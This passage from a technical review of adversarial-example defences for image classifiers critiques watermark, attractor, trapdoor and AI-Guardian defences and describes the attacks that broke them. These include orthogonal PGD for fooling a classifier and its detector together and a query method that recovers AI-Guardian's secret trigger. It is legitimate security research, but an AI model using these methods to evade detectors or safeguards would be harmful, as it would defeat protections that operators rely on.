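Colour images caused a more basic problem, because their red, green and blue values are correlated. When Li applied the DFT watermark directly to these values on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 88.3% to 38.1%. Li then tried two ways of separating the colour information. One used the Karhunen-Loève transform to find three uncorrelated mixtures of red, green and blue, and put the watermark into the mixture that varies most. The other converted the image to hue, saturation and brightness, and put the watermark into the hue. Both worked better, but their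 highest accuracies under attack were 63.2% and 60.0%, against DeepFool. Accuracy was lower against the other attacks, including PGD. The evidence for the defence therefore comes mainly from small greyscale images, which are much easier to protect than colour photographs.

### Weaknesses in the tests

Li's chapter doesn't state the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so readers can't compare its FGSM and PGD results with those of other defences. The budget was probably not tiny, since FGSM cut the undefended network's accuracy to 4.8%, but networks vary too much for readers to infer its value from that figure.

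The chapter also describes PGD unusually, as repeating its steps until the surrogate's answer changes, whereas PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps. On the 784-pixel classifier, with steps of 0.025, an attack that stops at the first wrong answer would stop after two steps, at a score of −0.96. Two more steps would use the rest of the budget and reach −2.92, leaving a much larger margin for differences between the surrogate and the real model. PGD still transferred better than FGSM in every row of the table, so the experiments may have used the normal version.

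A bigger problem is the comparison with the undefended network. That network's accuracies are identical under T1 and T2, and close to zero even for DeepFool, whose perturbations barely cross the boundary of the model they are computed on. This suggests that Li computed the perturbations on the undefended network itself. The defended network was tested only on perturbations from a surrogate. If so, the rise from 0.6% to 48.3% under PGD combines the effect of the watermark with the effect of keeping the weights private, which doesn't require a watermark.

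Two further experiments could separate these effects. One is to attack an ordinary network through a surrogate and measure how much accuracy the network keeps. The other is to let the attacker train a surrogate with the five real keys. If accuracy under PGD still stayed near 44%, keeping the keys secret would contribute nothing.

Li also gives the attacker access to the system's classification output, but neither T1 nor T2 uses it to improve the surrogate or to search for perturbations directly.

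### Can an attacker average over watermarks?

Li anticipates one adaptive attack, EOT, which averages over random draws, but argues that it can model only "perceptual transformations", such as cropping and changes of viewpoint. Li says EOT can't model watermarks because they add a secret message in an abstract frequency domain, so the attacker can't write down their distribution.

This misdescribes EOT, which needs only a way to draw random transformations and differentiate through them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), which introduced EOT, explicitly included more complicated operations, such as rendering a textured three-dimensional object.

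Li's T2 attacker can do both. They can draw as many sample watermarks as they like from the database that supplies the keys. The additive watermark above has a simple derivative, since changing an input pixel changes the same output pixel by the same amount. Changing Fourier magnitudes or singular values is more complicated, but also has a derivative except at special points, such as where a magnitude is zero. BPDA can handle any step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding.

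The attacker doesn't need the exact distribution either. Athalye and colleagues couldn't model every detail of printing, lighting and cameras, so they optimised over an approximation. They 3D-printed a turtle with a perturbed surface and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs. It labelled a perturbed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

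However, their attack used the classifier's weights, which the watermark attacker doesn't have. Averaging over watermarks would make a perturbation less dependent on particular keys, but the perturbation would still have to transfer between networks. An obvious test is to train several surrogates on different sets of keys and average their gradients. T2 trains the surrogate on substitute keys, but Li doesn't report averaging over many sets.

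Results from other secret-key defences suggest that the defence could pass or fail such a test. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) reports that accuracy stayed above 75% under an attack that combined ten surrogates trained with different keys. However, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on Li and colleagues' defence, so the only evidence for its robustness comes from its designers.

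### Watermarks that reveal tampering

A watermark can also protect a classifier by showing that someone has changed the image. In *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Sun and Yang proposed watermarking each image before an attacker can reach it. A detector then checks the watermark and passes the image to the classifier only if the watermark is intact. This defence doesn't depend on hiding the gradient, so the attacker may know every weight of the classifier.

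The defence needs a watermark that breaks under attack but survives normal use. *FastStamp* (2022) distinguishes fragile watermarks, which fail if even one bit of the image changes, from semi-fragile ones, which tolerate some harmless changes. Sun and Yang designed their semi-fragile watermark to survive JPEG compression at a quality setting of 50 or more.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. Sun and Yang measured FGSM perturbations in 100,000 blocks and found that most of the perturbations' energy was in the 16 lowest frequencies, so they put the watermark there. In each block, a secret key selects five of these 16 coefficients. Four carry one watermark bit each, in the last binary digit of the rounded value. The fifth supplies a reference bit, which scrambles the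 other four so that an attacker can't read them directly.

The detector uses the key to extract the watermark and rejects the image if more than 1% of the bits are wrong. A 224 by 224 image has 784 blocks and 3,136 watermark bits, so at most 31 bits may be wrong. An untouched image always passes. On average, 0.067% of the bits are wrong after one round of JPEG recompression, 0.82% after two and 2.1% after three, so the detector would reject many harmless images that people had saved several times. The watermark reduced classification accuracy by 0.63 percentage points on average across three ImageNet networks.

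Sun and Yang tested the system on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against three attackers. The first knew the network but not the defence. The second made the perturbations resistant to JPEG compression. The third knew how the detector worked and copied the last three bits of every coefficient that might carry the watermark. An attack counted as harmful if the detector accepted the image and the network's answer changed. The PGD budget was 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

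| Attacker | PGD detected | PGD harmful | Carlini-Wagner detected | Carlini-Wagner harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the network | 100.0% | 0.0% | 34.1% | 4.7% |
| Resists JPEG compression | 100.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 25.3% |
| Copies the watermark digits | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This reverses the pattern in Li's results. PGD makes large changes, which are easy to detect, while Carlini-Wagner perturbations are often small enough to leave the watermark intact. Lowering the error threshold from 1% to 0.25% cut the harmful share of JPEG-resistant Carlini-Wagner attacks from 25.3% to 5.8%, but the watermark then withstood only one round of recompression.

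The attacker who copied the digits got past the detector every time without knowing the key. The attacks still did little harm, because restoring the digits removed most of the perturbation.

But this attack was weaker than it could have been. It computed an ordinary perturbation and restored the digits only at the end, whereas a better attack would preserve them at every step. The watermark covers only 16 of the 64 brightness frequencies in each block, so an attacker can freely change the other frequencies and both colour channels. The Carlini-Wagner test also used $\kappa = 0$, which stops the attack at the decision boundary. That makes sense for avoiding detection, but once the detector accepts everything, a larger $\kappa$ would make the attack stronger. Bryniarski and colleagues developed their version of PGD to find perturbations that fool a classifier and a detector at once.

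Sun and Yang didn't test an attacker who can query the detector either. *Fraternal Twins* describes how attackers of ordinary watermarks query a detector repeatedly, changing the picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. Sun and Yang's detector rejects images without a valid watermark, so an attacker would instead look for changes that fool the classifier while the detector still accepts the image.

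The defence also depends on the defender handling the image before an attacker can. Sun and Yang suggest using it in cameras in factories and self-driving cars, which could add the watermark as they take the picture. A website that accepts photographs from strangers couldn't use it, because an attacker could perturb a photograph before uploading it. Even a trusted camera doesn't help if the perturbation is on the object being photographed. A camera that photographed the 3D-printed turtle would add a valid watermark, and the detector would accept the picture.

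## Why the smallest perturbations fail first and PGD's survive

Li's watermarks stopped DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on most images, but they stopped PGD on fewer than half. This is probably because the first two attacks look for the smallest change that works, which leaves almost no margin if the deployed model differs from the attacker's. PGD leaves more margin because it uses the whole perturbation budget.

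### Where each attack stops

DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020), and the Carlini-Wagner objective at $\kappa = 0$ does not reward going further. On the 784-pixel classifier, the clean image scores +1, DeepFool's image −0.02 and PGD's −2.92. If a defence raises every score by 0.3, DeepFool's image scores +0.28 and is classified correctly again, but PGD's scores −2.62 and is still misclassified.

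But a shift could just as easily lower DeepFool's image to −0.32. Random shifts alone would therefore correct the classification of only about half of these images, yet Li's defended network classified more than 90% of the DeepFool digits correctly. The attacker's larger problem is that they computed the perturbation for a different model, with some wrong gradient signs. If a stand-in for the 784-pixel classifier has weights of the right size but some wrong signs, DeepFool's perturbation fails once 8 of the 784 signs are wrong, while PGD's still works with as many as 291 wrong.

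### Resizing does nearly as well as a secret

Li also compared watermarking with six ordinary image transformations on MNIST. Resizing enlarged each digit from 28 by 28 pixels to 30 by 30, and padding added a border of zeros. Bit-depth reduction kept 4 bits per pixel, and JPEG compression used a quality of 75. The table gives the percentage accuracy under each attack.

| Defence | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
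|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Resizing | 92.8 | 92.1 | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Padding | 93.4 | 92.6 | 13.4 | 0.9 |
| Resizing and padding | 90.4 | 91.9 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 85.0 | 72.4 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| JPEG compression | 93.3 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.2 | 86.0 | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| Watermarking (DFT) | 94.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 | 48.3 |

(The first two watermarking figures are slightly higher than the 94.5% and 92.3% that Li gives elsewhere for what seems to be the same test.)

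Enlarging an image to 30 by 30 pixels involves no secret and, at a fixed size, no randomness. Yet its accuracy is within 2 points of watermarking's against both minimal-perturbation attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Padding comes within 1.4 points, a gap that could be chance if the test used 1,000 images, as Li's other tests did. High accuracy against these attacks is therefore no evidence that a secret helps.

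The methods differ only in the FGSM and PGD columns. Under PGD, watermarking keeps 48.3% accuracy and the best of the other transformations keeps 2.0%, but the watermark may not cause this difference. The other transformations' near-zero accuracy, like the undefended network's, suggests that only the watermarked network had private weights. Attacking a resized network through a surrogate as well would show whether the watermark is responsible.

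### Overfitting or distance from the boundary?

Li instead argues that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations generalise poorly to other models because many rounds of optimisation overfit them to the surrogate's parameters and training data.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) had already given this explanation for a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. With this defence, the ImageNet network Inception-v3 kept 98.3% accuracy under DeepFool and 96.9% under Carlini-Wagner, but only 52.4% under FGSM with a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. But the paper's only iterative attacks were minimal-perturbation ones, so these results can't show whether the iteration or the early stopping made them fail.

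In Li's MNIST tests, PGD did more damage than the single-step FGSM against every defence. PGD is also iterative, which suggests that iteration is not the main reason attacks fail to transfer. If Li's version of PGD did stop at the first wrong answer, its success came more from taking steps large enough to carry it well past the decision boundary than from using the whole perturbation budget.

The FGSM results of Xie and colleagues also support the boundary explanation. Raising the budget from 2 to 10 barely changed the undefended Inception-v3's accuracy, from 33.2% to 33.0%, but lowered the defended network's from 65.1% to 52.4%. The larger perturbation survived the resizing better, even though FGSM takes only one step at either budget and so has no extra opportunity to overfit.

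A more direct test is to raise $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes the attack continue past the boundary while keeping the surrogate and the optimisation method the same. The perturbations should then transfer better if distance from the boundary matters, but the extra optimisation shouldn't help if overfitting is the whole problem.

Carlini and Wagner tried this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of perturbations that transferred rose steadily from $\kappa = 0$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. Against a network with defensive distillation, they needed $\kappa = 40$. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar experiment, with 9,000 perturbed digits at each value of $\kappa$. Hardly any fooled the distilled network when $\kappa$ was small. The success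 rate peaked at $\kappa = 50$ and then fell, because perturbations with such a wide margin were hard to find even on the undefended network.

Raising $\kappa$ also worked against feature squeezing. This defence simplifies an image, for example by reducing its colour depth and smoothing it, and flags the image if the network's outputs for the original and simplified versions differ too much. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported a detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) attacked a version that combined several simplifications, using 100 images from each dataset. On MNIST, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack never succeeded at $\kappa = 10$, the value used in earlier tests of the defence, but it succeeded on 15% of images at $\kappa = 20$, 64% at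 30 and 87% at 40. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 32% at $\kappa = 10$ to 96% at 50.

However, these perturbations were also larger. On MNIST, their average $L_2$ length grew from 1.96 at $\kappa = 10$ to 3.59 at $\kappa = 40$, and the largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.83 of the full brightness range. Sharma and Chen argue that the images still look like the original digits, but most evaluations would rule out a change that large. The results show that a minimal-perturbation attack understates the danger, but not how much of that danger remains within a normal perturbation budget.

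A cleaner test would scale DeepFool's finished perturbation up to the size of PGD's. On the 784-pixel classifier, multiplying it by about 3.8 produces PGD's image exactly. On a real network, any remaining difference in transfer couldn't come from size, and overfitting would be the likely cause. Li reports neither this test nor the value of $\kappa$ in the watermark experiments.

Overfitting is real all the same. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared them under common settings on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. They computed most of the perturbations on a network called ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random start, fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images but a different network, VGG-16, on only 36.5%. FGSM fooled ResNet-50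 on just 49.2% but VGG-16 on 54.6%. (Part of this may be a matter of size. I-FGSM took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so a pixel reached the limit only if its gradient sign never changed.)

This is the reverse of Li's MNIST results, where PGD transferred better than FGSM. Li's surrogates had the same architecture and training images as the target, while VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have different architectures. Overfitting to the surrogate probably hurts transfer more when the target is less like it. Stopping at the surrogate's decision boundary can hurt transfer even when the two models are very similar.

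### What makes a perturbation transfer

Demontis and colleagues studied why attacks transfer using a small problem, telling handwritten 8s from 9s in 784-pixel images. They trained several kinds of classifier, and the attacker trained a surrogate on 5,900 separate images without querying the target. As their cosine formula predicts, the more closely the surrogate's gradient aligned with the target's, the closer the attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack.

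Attacks computed on simple surrogates, which strong regularisation had kept smooth, generally transferred better than attacks computed on complex ones. They transferred about as well when the simple surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the images. A complex model's loss has many small peaks whose positions depend on the particular training images. An attack can get stuck on one of these peaks even though the target has no peak in the same place. A smoother surrogate has fewer of these peaks, so an attack is less likely to get stuck.

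The experiment also included random forests, which classify an image by passing it through many trees of yes-or-no tests. They have no useful gradient, but small perturbations from most of the other models still fooled them. A model without a gradient can therefore be fooled by an attack that uses another model's gradient. For example, one tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests resisted attacks much better when detecting Android malware, where the attacker could change only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

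Later attacks try to keep the perturbation from depending on the details of one surrogate. One of the simplest additions is momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}.$$

The attack then steps in the direction of the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier total carries over to the next step. Directions that recur from step to step build up, and those that keep reversing cancel out.

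In another approach, input diversity, the attacker computes gradients on randomly altered copies of the image, so the perturbation can't rely on exact pixel positions. One such attack, DIM, resizes and pads the image at random, the same operation Xie and colleagues proposed as a defence. Other attacks use gradients from points around the current image to find a flat region, where the loss stays high in every direction and a small difference between models is less likely to undo the perturbation. An attacker can also look for one perturbation that fools every model in an ensemble of surrogates.

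The next table shows how these additions performed in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, measured by the percentage of images each target misclassified. All but the last row used ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are transformers, which have a quite different architecture.

| Attack | What it adds | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
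|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | More steps | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| DIM | Momentum, random resizing and padding | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 41.4 |
| MEF | A search for flat regions | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
| OPS | Many transformations and random nearby points | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |
| Basic ensemble | Four surrogates | (a surrogate) | 32.2 | 65.3 | 43.4 |

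With one surrogate and no queries, the strongest attack made an unfamiliar transformer misclassify more than 90% of the images. Both this attack and I-FGSM were allowed perturbations up to twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit, but I-FGSM succeeded on only 7.5% of the images. A defender who tested a hidden model with plain I-FGSM would therefore overestimate how well hiding it worked.

The adversarially trained network was the hardest to affect. Its error rate stayed near 40% under the simpler attacks, and that figure includes any images it would have got wrong without an attack. But an attack called DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the data distribution, raised the error rate to 70.8%.

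The choice of surrogate matters in other studies too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks greatly underestimate transfer attacks because they use only undefended surrogates. Letting the attacker also choose a defended surrogate made the expected loss of accuracy 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet. These results agree with the earlier transfer results of Mądry and colleagues.

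Hiding the model is more effective when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to combine, made ViT misclassify 63.2% of images when any error counted, but succeeded on only 41.5% when ViT had to output a chosen class, even with 300 steps instead of 10. Against the adversarially trained network, the targeted version succeeded on 0.2%.

Li's evaluation made the attacker's task easier by counting any error as a success, but it used plain FGSM and PGD with one surrogate at a time. Li reports no tests with momentum, input diversity or an ensemble of surrogates. The 48.3% accuracy under PGD is therefore best read as an upper limit on the watermarked network's accuracy against a stronger transfer attack with the same perturbation size.

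## Traps and watermarks built into the model

PGD perturbations computed on a surrogate also work on the hidden model because the two models' gradients point in roughly the same direction. Some defenders therefore no longer try to keep the gradient from attackers. They change the model so that following its gradient leads to images they can recognise as attacks. The defence lasts only as long as attackers can't work out from the model's behaviour what those images have in common.

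### Attractors: adding a watermark decoder to the scores

Li put watermarks into the inputs. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, leave the inputs alone and build a watermark decoder into the model. The decoder $W$ takes an image and outputs one number for each of $n$ secret messages, measuring how strongly the image correlates with that message. The original classifier $C$ outputs a score for each of $n$ classes. The defender adds the two lists and rescales the result:

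$$M(x) = \frac{C(x) + W(x)}{|C(x) + W(x)|}.$$

The score for class 3 now includes the correlation with message 3. An attacker who lowers the score of the correct class also unknowingly lowers the matching correlation. A separate detector uses only $W(x)$ and flags the image if any correlation is unusually high or low, or if the correlations vary too widely. After an untargeted attack, the lowest correlation usually reveals the original class.

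For this to work, the decoder must barely affect the scores of ordinary images while dominating the gradient. A function can do both if its values stay small but its slopes are steep, like the teeth of a saw. The main decoder divides the brightness range into equal intervals, whose midpoints stand alternately for 0 and 1. It measures how far each pixel is from the nearest midpoint that matches the message. As a pixel brightens, this distance repeatedly rises and falls.

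Suppose a defender adds a zigzag function of each pixel's brightness to the score of the 784-pixel classifier. Each zigzag ranges from −0.0005 to +0.0005, rising over three brightness levels (out of 255) and falling over the next three. Its slope is about 0.085, steeper than the real weights of 0.05, so the zigzag determines the sign of every gradient entry. On an ordinary image the zigzags mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only 0.008. But FGSM now gets about half the real signs wrong, so it does no better than random noise. PGD with very small steps moves each pixel into the nearest valley of its zigzag, where it stays. The image still scores about 0.6, and the zigzags now contribute −0.39 in total, nearly 50 times their typical effect, which makes the attack easy to detect.

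Zhang and colleagues call a point $x_0$ a *$\mu$-attractor* if the cosine between the gradient of the attacker's objective and the direction to $x_0$ is at least $1-\mu$ throughout some region around $x_0$. On MNIST, they report a cosine above 0.8 for the attractor nearest to a typical test image.

On CIFAR-10, adding the decoder lowered clean accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.0%. DeepFool still changed the model's answer on 99.5% of images, but the detector caught 98.1% of these, so the attack succeeded on 1.9% of images overall. PGD, with a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one, changed the answer on 94.6% of images, and the detector caught all of them. A larger budget helps little when the gradient leads into a trap. The detector also flagged 5% of clean images.

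These tests assume an attacker who can compute the combined model's gradients but doesn't know about the detector or notice that the model has two parts. The messages, the detector, the original classifier and its training data are secret. An attacker who holds the combined model's weights could remove the decoder, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a single "obfuscated" network to do both jobs. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which each attack succeeded.

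| Attacker | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Sees the class that the detector recovers | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Has the weights of the obfuscated network | 38.5 | 2.3 |
| Uses a surrogate against the obfuscated network | 25.3 | 59.0 |
| Uses a surrogate against an undefended network | 25.1 | 62.9 |

DeepFool did much better than PGD against the obfuscated network, the reverse of Li's results. Its small perturbations probably change the correlations too little to trigger the detector. Zhang and colleagues report reducing DeepFool's success rate to 0% by also flagging images whose top scores are too close. This check relies on DeepFool stopping at the boundary, so an attacker could respond by going a little further.

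The last two rows are the most damaging to the case for this defence. The surrogate was trained on a separate dataset with the same classes and had no attractors, so its gradient did not lead PGD towards them. PGD then succeeded almost as often as on an undefended network. Zhang and colleagues concede that transfer attacks can be effective. They propose putting an adversarially trained network inside the detector and flagging any image on which the two networks disagree. This cut PGD's success rate to 13.2%, but the improvement came from adversarial training, not the attractors.

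An attacker can also smooth out the zigzags. In the 784-pixel example, averaging the gradient across six brightness levels cancels them exactly, leaving a gradient with the same signs as the real weights. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of PGD that averaged gradients over random nearby points and over successive steps. With the detector flagging 0.5% of clean images, the attack succeeded on 24.3% of images against the original combination and 46.2% against the obfuscated network. The original combination resisted the attack better because it uses two interval widths, 3 and 128 levels, and averaging over a small neighbourhood doesn't cancel the wider zigzag.

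### Trapdoors: training a weakness into the network

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, train the trap into the network itself. They borrow the method from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a particular pattern, the *trigger*, makes the network output a class of the attacker's choice. Here the defender plants the backdoor. Each class $t$ gets its own trigger $\Delta_t$, made of five small squares of random noise that the defender blends faintly into the image. The network $F$ then trains on

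$$\min_\theta \; \ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda \sum_{t \neq y} \ell(t, F(x + \Delta_t)).$$

The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary images. The second trains it to assign any image containing trigger $t$ to class $t$. This gives the network an artificial weakness, which Shan and colleagues expect a gradient search to find more easily than the natural ones.

After training, the defender runs many triggered images through the network and averages their activations $g$ just before the softmax. The average is the trapdoor's *signature*, $S_t = \mathbb{E}[g(x+\Delta_t)]$. When the network later assigns an image $x'$ to class $t$, the detector computes

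$$\cos(g(x'), S_t) = \frac{g(x') \cdot S_t}{\|g(x')\| \, \|S_t\|}$$

and flags the image if the cosine is above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. The attacker may have all the network's weights, while the triggers, signatures, detector and training data stay secret.

With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of perturbed images at a false positive rate of 5%, across six attacks and four datasets. It caught every PGD image on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.04%. Raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had defeated feature squeezing, didn't help the attacker, as the detector caught 97–100% of these images, and all of them when $\kappa$ was above 80.

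Shan and colleagues also prove that an image whose activations resemble a trapdoor's will fool the network. The defence depends on the converse, that an image which fools the network will have activations resembling a trapdoor's, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved this.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a network that shows the gap. It combines an ordinary classifier $C$ with a trigger decoder $W$ and a trigger detector $D$:

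$$M(x) = D(x)\,W(x) + (1 - D(x))\,C(x).$$

On a triggered image $D$ is close to 1, so the trapdoor works. On a clean image and its close neighbours $D$ is close to 0, and the gradient is almost the same as the original classifier's. The network therefore fully meets the training goal, but its gradients never lead an attack to the trapdoor. Trapdoors produced by ordinary training do seem to attract standard attacks, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

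An attacker could also try to avoid the trapdoors by using a clean copy of the model. Shan and colleagues computed perturbations on the original network, before they added any trapdoor, and at most 3% of them worked on the trapdoored one. They conclude that removing a trapdoor is useless to an attacker. However, these attacks were targeted, meaning they had to produce one chosen class, and targeted attacks transfer poorly between models even without trapdoors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, targeted Carlini-Wagner perturbations from a surrogate fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on only 3.0% of images. The low transfer rate may therefore have little to do with the trapdoors.

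### Getting past a classifier and a detector together

After a conference accepted the trapdoor paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence. He broke the basic version in two and a half hours (*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini, 2020) and published a recording of the work.

The attack has to make the classifier wrong while keeping the detector's score low. The usual approach is to combine the two aims in one loss,

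$$\mathcal{L}(x') + \lambda\, d(x'),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong class, $d$ is the detector's score, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. Carlini found that $\lambda = 5$ was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. This reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random perturbed image a higher score than a random clean one, so a coin toss gets 0.5. Shan and colleagues had tried the same loss without success, and Carlini couldn't explain the difference.

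A fixed $\lambda$ is inefficient as well as hard to choose. The attack may keep lowering the detector's score while the classifier is still right, or keep making the classifier more wrong while the detector is still suspicious. Bryniarski and colleagues call this *perturbation waste*, because it uses up the budget on a goal that the attack has already met. The remedy is to work only on the goal that remains. For a target class $t$, the *selective* update steps against

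$$u = \begin{cases} \nabla \mathcal{L} & \text{if the classifier does not yet answer } t, \\ \nabla d & \text{if it does.} \end{cases}$$

This no longer needs $\lambda$, but the two kinds of step can undo each other. Suppose $\nabla \mathcal{L} = (3, 4)$ and $\nabla d = (-5, 0)$ for two pixels. A small step of size $\alpha$ against $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ lowers the classifier's loss by $25\alpha$ but raises the detector's score by $15\alpha$. The next detector step then pushes the first pixel back.

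The *orthogonal* update removes the part of the step that affects the other goal. It looks for a direction $u = \nabla \mathcal{L} - c\,\nabla d$ that leaves $d$ unchanged to first order, which requires $u \cdot \nabla d = 0$. Solving for $c$ gives

$$u = \nabla \mathcal{L} - \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L} \cdot \nabla d}{\|\nabla d\|^2}\, \nabla d.$$

In the example, $c = -15/25 = -0.6$ and $u = (0, 4)$. A step against $u$ lowers the classifier's loss by $16\alpha$ and doesn't change the detector's score. In general the loss falls by $\alpha \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2 \sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, so the attack makes progress unless they lie along the same line. When the detector's score is the remaining goal, the attack swaps the two gradients in the formula. (Carlini's paper prints $\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|\,\|\nabla d\|$ as the denominator, which gives a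 right angle only if the gradients are equally long or already perpendicular.)

Carlini worked selectively and kept the classifier steps orthogonal, which cut the detector's AUC to 0.02 within the original budget of 8/255. The detector caught none of the perturbed images at a false positive rate of 10%. An AUC that low means the detector nearly always scored perturbed images as less suspicious than clean ones. A defender could start flagging images with unusually low suspicion scores, but the attacker could then stop at a normal score.

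This attack used the secret signature, but Carlini also showed how to estimate it. The defence works because ordinary attacks produce images with activations close to the signature. An attacker with only the model's weights can therefore run an ordinary attack on many images, average the resulting activations, and use the average in place of the signature.

Shan and colleagues described the attacks in the final version of their paper and proposed a repair. They had found that random subsets of neurons also made effective signatures, so the detector compared only a random 5% of the neurons, and the defender could change the selection at any time. This cut the success rate on MNIST from about 90% to 40% for an attacker who knew the signature. An attacker who had to estimate the signature succeeded less than 40% of the time when the defender also planted several trapdoors per class. Shan and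 colleagues called these results preliminary and thought attackers could probably improve the estimate.

In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the repaired defence with the orthogonal update, in a method they named Orthogonal PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of only 0.01 and the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the attack produced the chosen wrong class and evaded the detector on 100% of images, whereas Shan and colleagues had reported a 2% success rate for attacks. The selective update alone reached 99.8%. When the detector was strict enough to flag half of all clean images, the orthogonal update succeeded on 93% and the selective update on 50.5%.

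Random sampling of neurons probably failed because a small sample gives nearly the same cosine as the full set. That had made sampling seem promising, but it would also let an image well below the threshold pass whichever neurons the defender picks. Bryniarski and colleagues gave their attacker direct access to the detector, so their result shows only that randomising the neurons doesn't protect a known signature. It doesn't show how well an attacker with only an estimate of the signature would do against the repaired version.

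### AI-Guardian: a trigger on every input

In *AI-Guardian*, Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) noticed that when an image contains both an adversarial perturbation and a backdoor trigger, the trigger usually determines the network's answer. So they add a secret trigger to every input, hoping it will override any perturbation.

The trigger consists of a mask $M$ and a pattern $Z$. The mask is 1 where the image stays as it is and 0 where the pattern replaces it:

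$$\tau(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M) \cdot Z.$$

The defender also chooses a secret permutation $P$ of the classes, because a trigger that always produced the same class would make the classifier useless. The defender then trains the network $f$ to output the correct class $y$ for an ordinary image and $P(y)$ for a triggered one. The deployed system adds the trigger to an image $x$, runs the network and reverses the permutation, so its output is $P^{-1}[f(\tau(x))]$. If $P$ turns 3 into 7, for example, the network outputs 7 for a triggered 3 and the system converts it back to 3.

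Zhu and colleagues report that this defence cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, lowered clean accuracy by 0.9% and added 0.36% to prediction time. The attacker may have the weights of $f$ and may query the deployed system for its scores, but doesn't know the mask, pattern or permutation. The defenders argued that the trigger never leaves the server, so an attacker would have to break into the server to get it.

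Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three secrets without breaking into the system. The attack recovered the mask first. Since the system discards the pixels that the pattern replaces, changing one of them in the input can't affect the output. Carlini queried the system with an all-black image, then with copies that each had a different single pixel lit. Any pixel that left every score unchanged belonged to the trigger. For a 28 by 28 image, this takes 785 queries.

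Carlini recovered the permutation using only the public network, without any queries. Because $f$ had been trained so that a fixed pattern turns class $y$ into class $P(y)$, that change of class should be unusually easy to cause. For every pair of classes, Carlini ran a ten-step search for a single perturbation that would turn many images of the first class into the second. The easiest target for each class $y$ was $P(y)$.

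With $M$ and $P$ known, the attacker can simulate the system for any guess $Z'$ at the pattern, and adjust the guess by gradient descent until the simulation gives the same scores as the real system:

$$\min_{Z'} \; \mathbb{E}_x \left\| P^{-1}[f(\tau(x))] - P^{-1}[f(M \cdot x + (1-M) \cdot Z')] \right\|.$$

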